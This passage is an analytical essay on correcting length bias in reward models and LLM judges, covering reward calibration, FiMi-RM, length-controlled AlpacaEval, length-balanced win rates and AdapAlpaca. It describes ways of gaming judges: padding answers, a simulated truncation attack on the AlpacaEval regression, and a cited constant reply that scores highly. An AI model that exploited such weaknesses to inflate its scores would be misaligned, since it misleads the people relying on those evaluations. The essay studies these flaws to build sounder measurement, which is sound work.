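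A local average has the same weakness as a wide length bucket, so the second method, locally weighted regression, fits a short straight line around each length. It uses a fixed fraction of the answers, those nearest in length, and gives the closest ones the most weight. An answer halfway to the edge of this neighbourhood gets a weight of 0.67, and one at the edge gets zero. It then repeats the fit three times, giving less weight to answers whose rewards lie far from the curve. Processing 300,000 answers takes 30 seconds on a single processor.

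Huang and colleagues tested the corrections on 33 reward models with RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The score is the percentage of pairs the reward model ranks correctly, averaged over four categories.

| Correction | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Flat penalty of 0.001 per character | 2.18 |
| Local average | 2.29 |
| Locally weighted regression | 2.93 |
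| Flat penalty, then locally weighted regression | 3.11 |

The 3.11-point gain in the paper's abstract comes from the combination in the last row. The regression alone gains 2.93 points, and the crude flat penalty gains about three quarters of that. Five of the 33 models did worse after the regression, by about one point at most.

I don't think these gains show that the method isolates padding, because RewardBench favours short answers. The paper's appendix reports that always picking the shorter answer is right 60% of the time on RewardBench, so almost any correction that pushes a reward model towards brevity should raise its score. The appendix also reports results with the correction multiplied by a constant $\gamma$. The average correlation between reward and length is close to zero at $\gamma = 1$, but the best RewardBench result came at $\gamma = 1.4$, where the reward models lean towards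 short answers.

The training experiments are better evidence. Huang and colleagues tested two language models with each of two reward models. For each of about 60,000 instructions, they scored five sampled answers and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a preference pair for DPO. In all four combinations, correcting the rewards raised the trained model's length-controlled win rate, which estimates the win rate at equal length, by 6.8 to 9.6 points. In one combination it rose from 41.8% to 51.4% while answers shrank from 2,404 characters to 1,867. The average score on eight other benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, was 0.9 to 3.0 points higher than with uncorrected rewards, but still lower than before DPO. Those benchmarks mostly check for correct answers, so a judge's length bias can't explain that gain.

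The flat penalty also did well here, with 50.0% in the combination just mentioned. But its effect depends on each reward model's scale. A deduction of 0.001 per character may be huge for a model whose rewards run from 0 to 1 and trivial for one whose rewards run from −20 to 20. When Huang and colleagues used reward models to rank 184 language models, the flat penalty made no difference for one reward model and reduced another's agreement with human rankings.

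The method's weak point is that it depends on assuming answers of any two lengths are equally good on average, apart from the bias. If longer answers are in fact more useful, the correction also removes the reward for that usefulness. A flexible curve is no better than the slope $b$ at telling useful content from padding. Huang and colleagues suggest lowering or raising $\gamma$ when the assumption fails, but to choose $\gamma$ the evaluator must already know how much of the length effect is padding.

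### The effect of length levels off

A curve should at least describe the trend better than one slope for all lengths. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) examined the curve's shape in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. They trained reward models on Anthropic's dialogue preference data, sorted the test answers by length into 25-token bins, and plotted the average reward in each bin. They also trained a small network to predict the reward from the answer's length alone. The network's curve rises almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then becomes much flatter and in some cases falls slightly.

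A single slope fitted to such data is too shallow for short answers and too steep for long ones. A constant per-token penalty tuned on 50-token answers would deduct points from a 400-token answer even for extra length that the reward model had not rewarded. The earlier example with $b = 0$ and $a = 0.40$ has the same shape, so this failure is plausible.

The bend at 100 tokens is probably specific to this dataset of short dialogue replies. In PIKA, answers average around 5,000 characters, and length still correlates with reward. The curve also pools answers to different prompts, so differences between the prompts could cause part of the bend. Questions that call for 200-token replies may be harder to answer well than questions that call for 80-token replies.

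Zhao and colleagues use the curve to retrain the reward model, a method they call FiMi-RM. Training alternates every eight steps between updating the small network to track the current length bias and updating the reward model. The reward model is trained to keep predicting human choices while making its scores uncorrelated with the network's output. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on held-out human preferences, split by whether people chose the longer or the shorter answer.

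| | All pairs | Longer answer chosen | Shorter answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, standard | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The standard Gemma model scored below chance on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, and FiMi-RM largely fixed this. But FiMi-RM lost almost 12 points on pairs where people preferred the longer answer, and total accuracy hardly changed for either model. Zhao and colleagues interpret the loss as the removal of a shortcut, since a model that always picked the longer answer would score 100% on those pairs without understanding anything. That is fair, but people presumably preferred some of the longer answers because they were more informative, and the table can't show how many of the lost points came from such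 pairs. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that people may truly prefer detail.

As in the work of Huang and colleagues, the results after optimisation are more persuasive than the accuracy figures. With the Qwen models, picking the best of eight answers with FiMi-RM gave a length-controlled win rate of 72.6% against the starting policy, compared with 68.3% for the standard reward model and 69.2% for a flat length penalty. FiMi-RM also reduced the average answer from 148 tokens to 125. With DPO, the win rates were 62.2% for FiMi-RM, 58.6% for the standard reward model and 57.7% for the flat penalty.

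### Calibration that worked across prompts and failed within them

The curve in Post-hoc Reward Calibration averages the rewards of answers to many different prompts. The invented table suggests that subtracting such a pooled trend can make the preference within each prompt worse. Lamparth and colleagues found this in real reward models.

They re-evaluated the locally weighted regression on four strong recent reward models and an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model generated 64 answers to each prompt. They fitted the correction on one set of prompts and tested it on another, which had 512 prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark and 807 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. For each test prompt, they selected the answer that each reward model scored highest, with and without the correction.

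The correction succeeded by the usual measure, the pooled correlation between reward and length. On AlpacaEval, the average absolute value of that correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But the average absolute within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The table shows the AlpacaEval results for each reward model. The length-adjusted win rate compares the answers picked with the correction to those picked without it, so 50% means no difference.

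| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation before | After | Win rate of corrected picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |

After the length correction, all four recent models tended to score shorter answers to the same prompt higher. Three had previously tended to score longer answers higher, while the Allen AI model's slight tendency to favor shorter ones grew. In three of the four, the new tendency was stronger than the original one.

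On GSM8K the correction erred in the opposite direction. The recent models' within-prompt correlations rose from almost zero (−0.024 to +0.030) to between +0.074 and +0.146. This is probably because harder problems need longer solutions and get lower rewards, so reward falls with length across problems. Subtracting that falling curve gives longer answers a bonus. The Allen AI model's picks were correct 71.5% of the time before the correction and 67.9% after it, while the other four reward models' accuracy changed by 0.6 points or less.

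The harm to the selected answers was therefore small in most cases. The AlpacaEval win rates all lie within two points of 50%, with two models significantly worse and two significantly better. Lamparth and colleagues also kept $\gamma$ at 1 for every model. A tuned value might have done better, although no single $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 could have removed a within-prompt preference that was already negative. The experiment is much stronger evidence that a pooled correlation near zero doesn't show that a reward model has stopped responding to length among answers to the same prompt, where selection happens.

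The age of the reward models probably explains much of the difference between this result and the large gains that Huang and colleagues saw after DPO, which also relied on choosing among answers to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues trained policies with 2024 reward models that had a strong length bias, and the most biased models benefited most. In the re-evaluation, the correction also worked as intended on the old DeBERTa model, whose within-prompt correlation on GSM8K fell from +0.297 to +0.015. The developers of the recent models had already trained them to resist length bias, so there was little left to remove within prompts, but the pooled trend remained and subtracting it overcorrected.

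One way to avoid the problem is to learn the correction from answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues take the reward model's internal activations for long and short answers to the same questions, compute the average difference between the two groups, and remove that direction from the activations before the model computes its score. In the re-evaluation, this lowered the average within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.10 to 0.04, and the corrected picks won more than half of the comparisons for four of the five reward models. The Allen AI model was again the exception, at 46.2%, worse than with the calibration curve. On GSM8K, nearly all of the improvement came from DeBERTa. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers, so it would be good for researchers with no stake in either method to repeat the comparison.

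An evaluator without access to a model's activations can fit the calibration curve to differences instead. Huang and colleagues did this in one experiment, in which GPT-4 acted as a judge and compared each of 184 language models with the same baseline model. They used the inverse of the logistic function to convert each preference probability into a reward difference, then fitted the curve to these reward differences against the difference in length between the two answers. The correction raised the rank correlation from 0.927 to 0.974 between the judge's ranking of the models and one based on human votes.

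Prompt effects cancel out of these differences, but variation between the models remains. If the better models among the 184 also tend to write longer answers, a curve fitted to all of them together counts part of their quality as an effect of length. Giving each model its own intercept, like $a$ in the difference regression, helps separate a model's quality from the length of its answers.

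## AlpacaEval: estimating the win rate at equal length

The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval applies this idea to win rates. AlpacaEval, which Stanford researchers released in 2023, is a benchmark of 805 fairly simple English instructions. The model under test answers each one, and an LLM judge compares the answer with a fixed baseline model's answer. In the benchmark's second version, a November 2023 preview of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo is both judge and baseline. The software records the judge's probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the raw win rate is the average of these 805 probabilities.

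AlpacaEval's creators initially didn't correct for length because people, like the judge, seemed to prefer longer answers. According to the project's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval* page, when two answers differed by more than 30 characters, human annotators chose the longer one 64% of the time and the first version's GPT-4 judge chose it 68% of the time. But once AlpacaEval had a public leaderboard, developers could raise their models' rankings by making the answers longer. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) therefore set out to estimate what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

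### The regression, term by term

Their method is a logistic regression, like the one Stiennon and colleagues fitted to human votes in 2020. For a tested model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, it predicts the log odds that the judge prefers the tested model's answer:

$$\log \frac{P(m \succ b \mid x)}{P(b \succ m \mid x)} = \underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b} \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}$$

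The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline, and it is the same for every instruction.

In the length term, $\ell_m - \ell_b$ is the difference between the two answers' lengths, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference over all the instructions. The tanh function maps their ratio to the range from −1 to 1. It equals 0.76 when the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, 0.96 at two and 0.995 at three, so beyond two standard deviations extra length hardly changes the prediction. Zhao and colleagues later found a similar levelling-off in reward models. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference between these two models.

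The instruction term accounts for the baseline being better at some tasks than others. The coefficient $\gamma_x$ is positive for instructions on which other models tend to do well against the baseline, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ measures how closely the tested model follows that pattern.

Dubois and colleagues estimate $\gamma_x$ once, from all the models on the leaderboard (more than 120 at the time). They then hold those values fixed and fit the other coefficients separately for each model, using its own 805 comparisons. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the old models' scores.

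To get the length-controlled win rate, they delete the length term and average the remaining predictions over the instructions:

$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}}(m, b) = 100 \cdot \frac{1}{805} \sum_x \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

In an invented example with three instructions, suppose the model term is −0.4, $\phi_{m,b}$ is 0.9, $s$ is 600 characters and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ is 0.5.

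| Instruction | Length difference | $\gamma_x$ | Length term | Win probability | At equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain inflation | +600 | 0.2 | +0.69 | 60% | 43% |
| Write a fable | +1,200 | −1.0 | +0.87 | 49% | 29% |
| Fix a spreadsheet formula | −300 | 1.2 | −0.42 | 45% | 55% |
| Average | | | | 51% | 42% |

For the first instruction, the log odds are −0.4 + 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.39, which the logistic function converts to a 60% chance of winning. Without the length term, the log odds are −0.3, or 43%. The correction raises the prediction for the third instruction because the tested model wrote the shorter answer there. Overall, the model seemed slightly better than the baseline but is clearly worse at equal length.

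### Why the baseline still scores 50%

If the baseline is compared with itself, the two values of $\theta$ cancel, as do the two values of $\psi$, and the length difference is zero. The log odds are then zero and the win rate is 50%, whatever the fitted values are. Swapping the two models flips the sign of every term, so their win rates still add up to 100%.

Cruder corrections lose these properties. The length-normalised win rate, which members of the AlpacaEval community proposed in early 2024, divides the raw win rate by a function of the lengths of the two models' answers. If the divisor is 1.2 for the wordier model and 0.8 for its opponent, the wordier model's 70% win rate becomes 58% and the opponent's 30% becomes 38%. The two then add up to 96% instead of 100%.

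### What the method is trying to estimate

Dubois and colleagues treat answer length as a mediator between the choice of model and the judge's preference, and they aim to estimate only the part of the model's effect that doesn't pass through length.

Statisticians call this a controlled direct effect. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, a review of epidemiological studies, defines it as how much the outcome would change on average if we changed the exposure and fixed the mediator at the same level for everyone. Here the exposure is the choice of model, the outcome is the judge's preference, and the mediator is the length difference, which is fixed at zero.

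The estimate has a causal meaning only if nothing outside the regression influences both the mediator and the outcome. The instruction term accounts for the fact that some tasks call for long answers and also happen to suit the tested model. But the regression doesn't include a model's knowledge of a topic. If a model writes longer answers on the topics where its knowledge is strongest, and wins on them because of that knowledge, $\phi_{m,b}$ will include some of the reward for knowledge.

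*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that when exposure and mediator interact, the controlled direct effect depends on the level of the mediator. For example, a model might beat the baseline when both write two sentences and lose when both write two pages. The AlpacaEval regression can't represent this because it includes only the difference between the lengths.

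### Asking models to be brief or thorough

To test whether the correction worked, Dubois and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt, asking the model either to give as much detail as possible or to be as concise as it could without leaving out necessary information. The table gives each model's win rate with the concise and the verbose prompt, and the gap between the two in percentage points. The models are all from 2023, so their scores are now only of historical interest.

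| Model | Raw win rate, concise to verbose | Gap | Controlled win rate, concise to verbose | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.4 | 41.9% to 51.6% | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 10.9 | 23.0% to 23.2% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% to 23.2% | 13.8 | 21.6% to 33.8% | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 15.2 | 18.2% to 30.3% | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 5.4 | 15.8% to 22.0% | 6.2 |
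| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% to 2.9% | 0.9 | 4.5% to 6.8% | 2.3 |

Depending on a single sentence in the prompt, the baseline model's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. After the correction, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The researchers measured sensitivity to the prompt as the standard deviation across the three prompts relative to the score, which fell from 25% to 10%.

But the baseline is one of the models for which the length correction looks most effective. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the gap between the concise and verbose prompts shrank only from 13.8 points to 12.2, and for Claude 2.1 from 15.2 to 12.1. For GPT-3.5 Turbo it grew slightly, from 5.4 points to 6.2, although the model's scores roughly doubled.

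It's hard to say how small these gaps should be, because even a perfect measure of content would change somewhat. A model that tries to be brief may drop a useful caveat, and one that tries to be thorough may add a helpful example. The baseline's length-controlled win rate fell 8.1 points from its usual 50% when it was concise and rose only 1.6 points when it was verbose. Perhaps brevity removed real content while verbosity mostly added padding, but the correction may also work less well for short answers. People would have to rate the content of the answers to settle this.

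### Agreement with human rankings

The second test compared AlpacaEval with Chatbot Arena, a website where people put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Over the 38 models on both leaderboards, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

Across 38 models, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 reduces the typical difference between a model's places on the two leaderboards from about 3.8 to about 2.2 (root mean square). But 38 models is a small sample, and the researchers' bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07 for the difference between the correlations. They also compared several corrections on the same models, which tends to make the best one look slightly better than it is. The Arena's voters may also favour long answers, which its operators later tried to address with style control.

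The changes on the leaderboard of 19 March 2024 show which models the correction helped. The baseline's answers averaged 2,049 characters.

| Model | Mean length | Raw | Controlled | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Snorkel's Mistral, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |
| Guanaco 13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | down 12 |

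Commercial models, which mostly wrote shorter answers, rose when compared at equal length. The models that fell most were open models that their developers had tuned on preferences. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's length bias, since their developers were likely to target AlpacaEval. The pattern doesn't prove this, because preference tuning can lengthen answers even when developers aren't targeting a leaderboard.

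The length-normalised win rate did surprisingly well in comparison, with a correlation of 0.96 and 15% sensitivity to the verbosity prompts. An evaluator who only needs a rough ranking would lose little by using it.

### The truncation attack

A developer could try to exploit the length correction. Dubois and colleagues simulated this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9% in a version without protection against this exploit.

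For example, suppose the attacker truncates 95% of the answers and leaves 5% intact. The truncated answers win 1% of the time and the intact ones win 60% of the time, so the raw win rate is about 4%. Every truncated answer is far shorter than the baseline's, so its tanh value is close to −1, while the intact answers have a value of 0. Ignoring the instruction term, the regression fits both groups with a model term of 0.4 and a length coefficient of 5, so the length term accounts for the whole difference between them. Setting the length difference to zero removes that term and gives a length-controlled win rate of 60%.

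Regularisation defends against this by penalising large values of $\phi_{m,b}$ during fitting. If the penalty limits the coefficient to 2 in this example, length can no longer explain all the losses, so the model term has to fall to about −1.4 and the length-controlled win rate drops to 19%. In the real test, regularisation lowered the attacker's score from 25.9% to 12.2%, and the researchers report no noticeable effect on honest models.

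The defence is only partial, since 12.2% is still more than three times the raw win rate. But this attack would have been pointless, even without the defence, because submitting the original answers would have scored higher. The unmodified versions of GPT-4 among the leaderboard's top 15 all had length-controlled win rates of at least 30.2%. The test is therefore better evidence that the estimate can be badly wrong when length and quality vary together than that cheats could have used the attack to raise their scores.

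### When one model is always longer

The same regularisation almost removes the length correction when the tested model's answers are always much longer than the baseline's. Suppose they are 2,000 characters longer on average, and the standard deviation of the difference is 400. A typical difference is then five standard deviations, so tanh is practically 1 for nearly every instruction. The length term becomes a constant, and the regression can't separate a constant bonus for length from a constant advantage in quality. Because regularisation keeps $\phi_{m,b}$ small, the model term includes the bonus instead, and the length-controlled win rate ends up close to the raw one.

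If the model never wrote an answer about as long as the baseline's, its win rate at equal length is an extrapolation whichever formula is used, as is the intercept in a regression of reward difference on token difference. An evaluator can check for this by counting how many of the model's 805 answers are within, say, 10% of the baseline's length.

Experiments from 2024 show how much results can depend on the correction. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with a method that repeatedly samples answers from the model, has GPT-4o rate them alongside an answer of its own, and trains on the resulting pairs. They then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. In the results below, GPT-4o was both the judge and the opponent.

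| Version of the method | Mean length (characters) | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5,324 | 41.8% | 43.9% |
| Only pairs in which GPT-4o's answer is rated higher | 4,802 | 38.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4o's answer always counts as better | 3,207 | 42.0% | 35.2% |
| No GPT-4o answers | 2,648 | 40.9% | 37.0% |

The full method looks clearly best by length-controlled win rate, but two other versions are within a point of it by raw win rate. The correction lowered the win rates of the two versions with the shortest answers by 4 to 7 points, barely changed that of the next shortest, and raised that of the longest by 2 points. This is strange, because the correction is meant to remove the advantage of longer answers.

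A possible innocent explanation is that the longest answers rambled and the judge marked them down. In that case $\phi_{m,b}$ would be negative, and the correction would credit the model for more concise answers that it never wrote. In a separate run of the full method, about 5% of answers reached or nearly reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, so some of them probably rambled. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the full method's advantage depends on the length adjustment, and that they haven't validated it for answers this long. Until somebody compares answers of similar length, the raw win rates give little reason to prefer the full method.

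They also warn about the standard errors that AlpacaEval prints. In their evaluations, the standard error was as high as 1.9 points for the raw win rate but at most 0.26 points for the length-controlled win rate. The smaller figure covers only the error of the regression fit and leaves out the uncertainty from sampling just 805 instructions, so a one-point lead that looks solid could easily be noise. Resampling the instructions and refitting the regression each time would give a more accurate interval.

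### What equal length leaves out

Not every user wants even a perfect estimate of the win rate at equal length. Dubois and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that the user wants to compare the two models as if their answers had the same length. If a model's answers are longer because they include something like the ibuprofen warning, the length-controlled win rate may remove much of the credit for it.

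It's also unclear what the shorter answer would contain. Cutting 100 words from a 300-word answer could remove repetition or a warning, and a judge should react very differently to the two cuts. The regression predicts the preference from the correlation between length and winning in the data. If longer answers won mostly because they were more informative, the prediction at equal length describes a model whose answers have lost information.

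The human votes on AlpacaEval's own data make it harder to decide how much of the length effect to remove. If people truly prefer the longer of two answers 64% of the time, a judge that does so 68% of the time is nearly right, and removing its entire length effect would overcorrect. The benchmark's maintainers suspect that the 64% has more to do with how they collected the votes than with true human preference, since their crowd-workers tended to favour style over accuracy. They may be right, but this can't be checked from the votes alone. The higher correlation with Chatbot Arena is the best evidence that the correction did more good than harm for the models of early 2024.

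Controlling for length doesn't make a judge reliable, because a reply can exploit other weaknesses. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) later reported that a constant reply unrelated to the instructions achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

### Use in 2026

The official leaderboard is no longer updated. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's guide, dates the leaderboard's last update to 27 December 2024. OpenAI no longer offers the original judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists two shutdown dates for that version, 26 March and 23 October 2026, and both have passed. The baseline's saved answers remain usable, but researchers who relied on OpenAI for the judge now need a different one.

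Researchers who develop preference-training methods still widely use the length-controlled win rate. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) and *LSC-DPO* (2026) both report it as their primary result. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports scores from the original judge, most of them copied from a 2024 paper. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the old GPT-4 Turbo answers as the baseline but uses GPT-4.1 as the judge.

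Scores from different judges aren't comparable, even with the same answers and the same regression. Dubois and colleagues tested three judges in 2024, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had a length-controlled win rate of 30.2% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 20.5% with Claude 3 Opus and 34.3% with Mistral Large. All three judges ranked the five models in that test in the same order, so rankings may depend less on the judge than scores do.

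But a result in *LSC-DPO* suggests that even rankings can change when both the benchmark and the judge change. The paper used Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, to test models that an earlier project had trained with various preference methods. All of them scored below the model they had started from, although they had improved on AlpacaEval. In response, *LSC-DPO* kept AlpacaEval as a main evaluation, which is questionable because the conflict could equally mean that the AlpacaEval gains were specific to that benchmark's simple instructions or old judge.

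The regression is also used outside the benchmark. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) uses it to compare translations and puts the minimum at about 400 items per comparison. The controlled and raw win rates in that paper differ by only 1 or 2 points, probably because the source text largely fixes how long a translation can be. According to *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), Arena-Hard's second version makes a similar correction by adding length as a feature to the Bradley-Terry model that turns the judge's pairwise decisions into scores. EvalScope, a general evaluation toolkit, includes a version of the benchmark called *alpaca eval*, but according to its page, it doesn't support the length-controlled win rate, so its scores are raw win rates that still contain the length bias.

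## AdapAlpaca: comparing answers of about the same length

The AlpacaEval regression needs a formula for how length affects the judge, and it has to extrapolate when one model nearly always writes longer answers. A length-matched comparison avoids both by using only pairs of answers that are about equally long, but there may be few such pairs.

Viet Hoang Tran Duong proposed a rougher version of this idea for AlpacaEval in 2024, the length-balanced win rate. It splits the prompts into those where the tested model's answer is longer than the baseline's and those where it is shorter, and gives both groups the same weight:

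$$W_{\text{balanced}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(W_{\text{longer}} + W_{\text{shorter}}\right)$$

Suppose a model writes the longer answer on 80% of prompts, winning 60% of those and 35% of the rest. Its raw win rate is 55% and its length-balanced win rate is 47.5%. *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (2024) used this calculation to track a model over several rounds of training. The raw win rates against the starting model were higher in the later rounds.

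The split ignores how much longer an answer is, so 10 extra characters count the same as 3,000. Dubois and colleagues still found that the method's correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.95, slightly above the raw win rate's 0.94 but below the regression's 0.98. The method did much worse against the truncation attack, which raised the length-balanced win rate 40.8 points above the raw one, compared with 8.5 points for the regression.

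This happens because one of the groups can contain very few answers. Suppose the attacker truncates 780 of the 805 answers and leaves intact 25 strong ones that are slightly longer than the baseline's. If the truncated answers win 1% of the time and the intact ones 88%, the raw win rate is 3.7%. The length-balanced win rate is (88 + 1) / 2 = 44.5%, because the 25 intact answers count as much as the 780 truncated ones. These counts are invented, but they reproduce the gain of 40.8 points.

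Honest models can have the same problem. If a model writes the longer answer on 765 of the 805 prompts, half of its score depends on the other 40. With win rates near 50%, the standard error of that score is about 4 points, compared with 1.8 for the raw win rate.

### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, match lengths more closely. They start from a theory of why longer answers win, in which the quality a judge perceives depends on the answer's desirability and its information mass. Desirability is the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It depends on properties such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, and is by definition independent of length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length.

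They tested the theory on AlpacaEval's baseline model, so unmodified answers have a win rate of 50%. They changed desirability alone by asking for answers with a particular virtue or flaw and regenerating them until their information mass was within 0.005 of the original answers'. They changed information mass by asking for concise or detailed answers. The table shows some of the AlpacaEval results.

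| Type of answer | Information mass | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.57 | 50.0% |
| Logical | 0.57 | 57.1% |
| Illogical | 0.57 | 3.0% |
| Full of unrelated details | 0.58 | 9.3% |
| Unmodified answer repeated three times | 0.57 | 13.0% |
| Concise | 0.48 | 16.0% |
| Detailed | 0.61 | 66.3% |

The illogical answers lost, as expected. The repeated answers tripled the word count without adding information, and the judge didn't reward that. They did better with weaker judges, winning 24.6% of the time with Llama 3 70B and 46.7% with Llama 3 8B.

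This doesn't establish that length matters only because longer answers contain more information. An answer repeated three times is obviously defective, so the judge may have penalised the repetition more than it rewarded the length. Comparing the concise and detailed answers doesn't separate length from information either, because the detailed answers were both more informative and longer, averaging 488 words against 112.

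The measure of information is also fairly crude. Hu and colleagues convert the instructions and answers into vectors, lists of numbers that represent the text, and compute

$$H(Z \mid X) = H(X, Z) - H(X)$$

where $X$ stands for the instructions, $Z$ for the answers and $H$ for an entropy that is higher when the vectors vary in more directions. (Another appendix describes the measure as an average entropy per token, which is a different quantity.) Nothing in the formula checks whether the information is true.

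Judges can make the same mistake. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges on answers to questions about images. At first, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to just above chance. Matching lengths wouldn't fully fix this, because two equally long answers can differ in how informative they seem.

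### Five reference answers for every prompt

AdapAlpaca keeps AlpacaEval's 805 instructions but replaces the single baseline answer with five reference answers of different lengths. Hu and colleagues generated these references by telling GPT-4 to answer each instruction within a given word range. To evaluate a model, they count the words in its answer, pick the reference from the same range, and ask the judge which is better. For example, the judge compares a 512-word answer with a reference of 400 to 600 words.

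They also compared each set of references with AlpacaEval's original baseline answers, which average 364 words.

| Interval (words) | Mean length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The same model's raw win rate ranges from 21% to 71%, depending only on the word limit. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop in the last row to lower desirability, for instance because very long answers are less consistent. If so, desirability depends on length in practice, however it is defined. The 36.2% is less informative because it is an extrapolation from answers of 800 words or more.

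They then used AdapAlpaca to check how much of DPO's benefit comes from longer answers. They tested three sizes of TÜLU 2, an open model family, before and after DPO.

| Model | Mean words | AlpacaEval raw win rate | AdapAlpaca win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 to 283 | 3.6% to 8.3% | 5.8% to 9.0% |
| 13B | 193 to 277 | 4.4% to 10.8% | 8.1% to 13.2% |
| 70B | 184 to 267 | 7.3% to 15.7% | 10.9% to 17.9% |

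All six win rates are higher on AdapAlpaca, where the models are no longer compared with much longer baseline answers. The only change in ranking is that the 70B model without DPO overtook the 7B model with DPO.

Measured in percentage points, 68% to 84% of the gain from DPO remains on AdapAlpaca. Percentage points are a poor scale for win rates this low, because going from 4% to 8% is a bigger relative improvement than going from 10% to 14%. In log odds, the scale that the AlpacaEval regression uses, 53% to 67% of the gain remains. So DPO did more than lengthen the answers, but length contributed a substantial part of the measured improvement.

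The wide intervals make even this estimate uncertain. A 190-word answer is compared with references that average 146 words, but a 210-word answer is compared with references that average 355. DPO raised the models' average lengths from around 200 words to around 275, so on many prompts it probably moved the answer into the next interval, where the references are much longer. AdapAlpaca may therefore understate DPO's improvement at truly equal length.

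### Checking the matched comparisons against people

Hu and colleagues asked 25 people with expertise in language models to judge GPT-4's answers under three prompts, which asked for concise answers, detailed answers, and answers that were detailed, relevant and logical. The table gives win rates against the original baseline and the AdapAlpaca references.

| Prompt | People, original baseline | Length-controlled, original baseline | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
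|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

With references of about the same length, the judge's win rates differed from human raters' by only 1 point on average. The average gap was also about 1 point when the researchers repeated the study with answers from Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B.

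The length-controlled win rate estimates the result at equal length, so human votes against length-matched references are a better target for it than votes against the original baseline, where the answers differed in length. It differs from the matched votes by 5.7 points on average, and from the original-baseline votes by 16. (The 2024 version of the paper swaps the matched results for the last two rows, but this doesn't change either average.) It is therefore unfair to use the 16-point gap, as Hu and colleagues do, as evidence that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. AdapAlpaca still does better, though by much less than the published comparison suggests.

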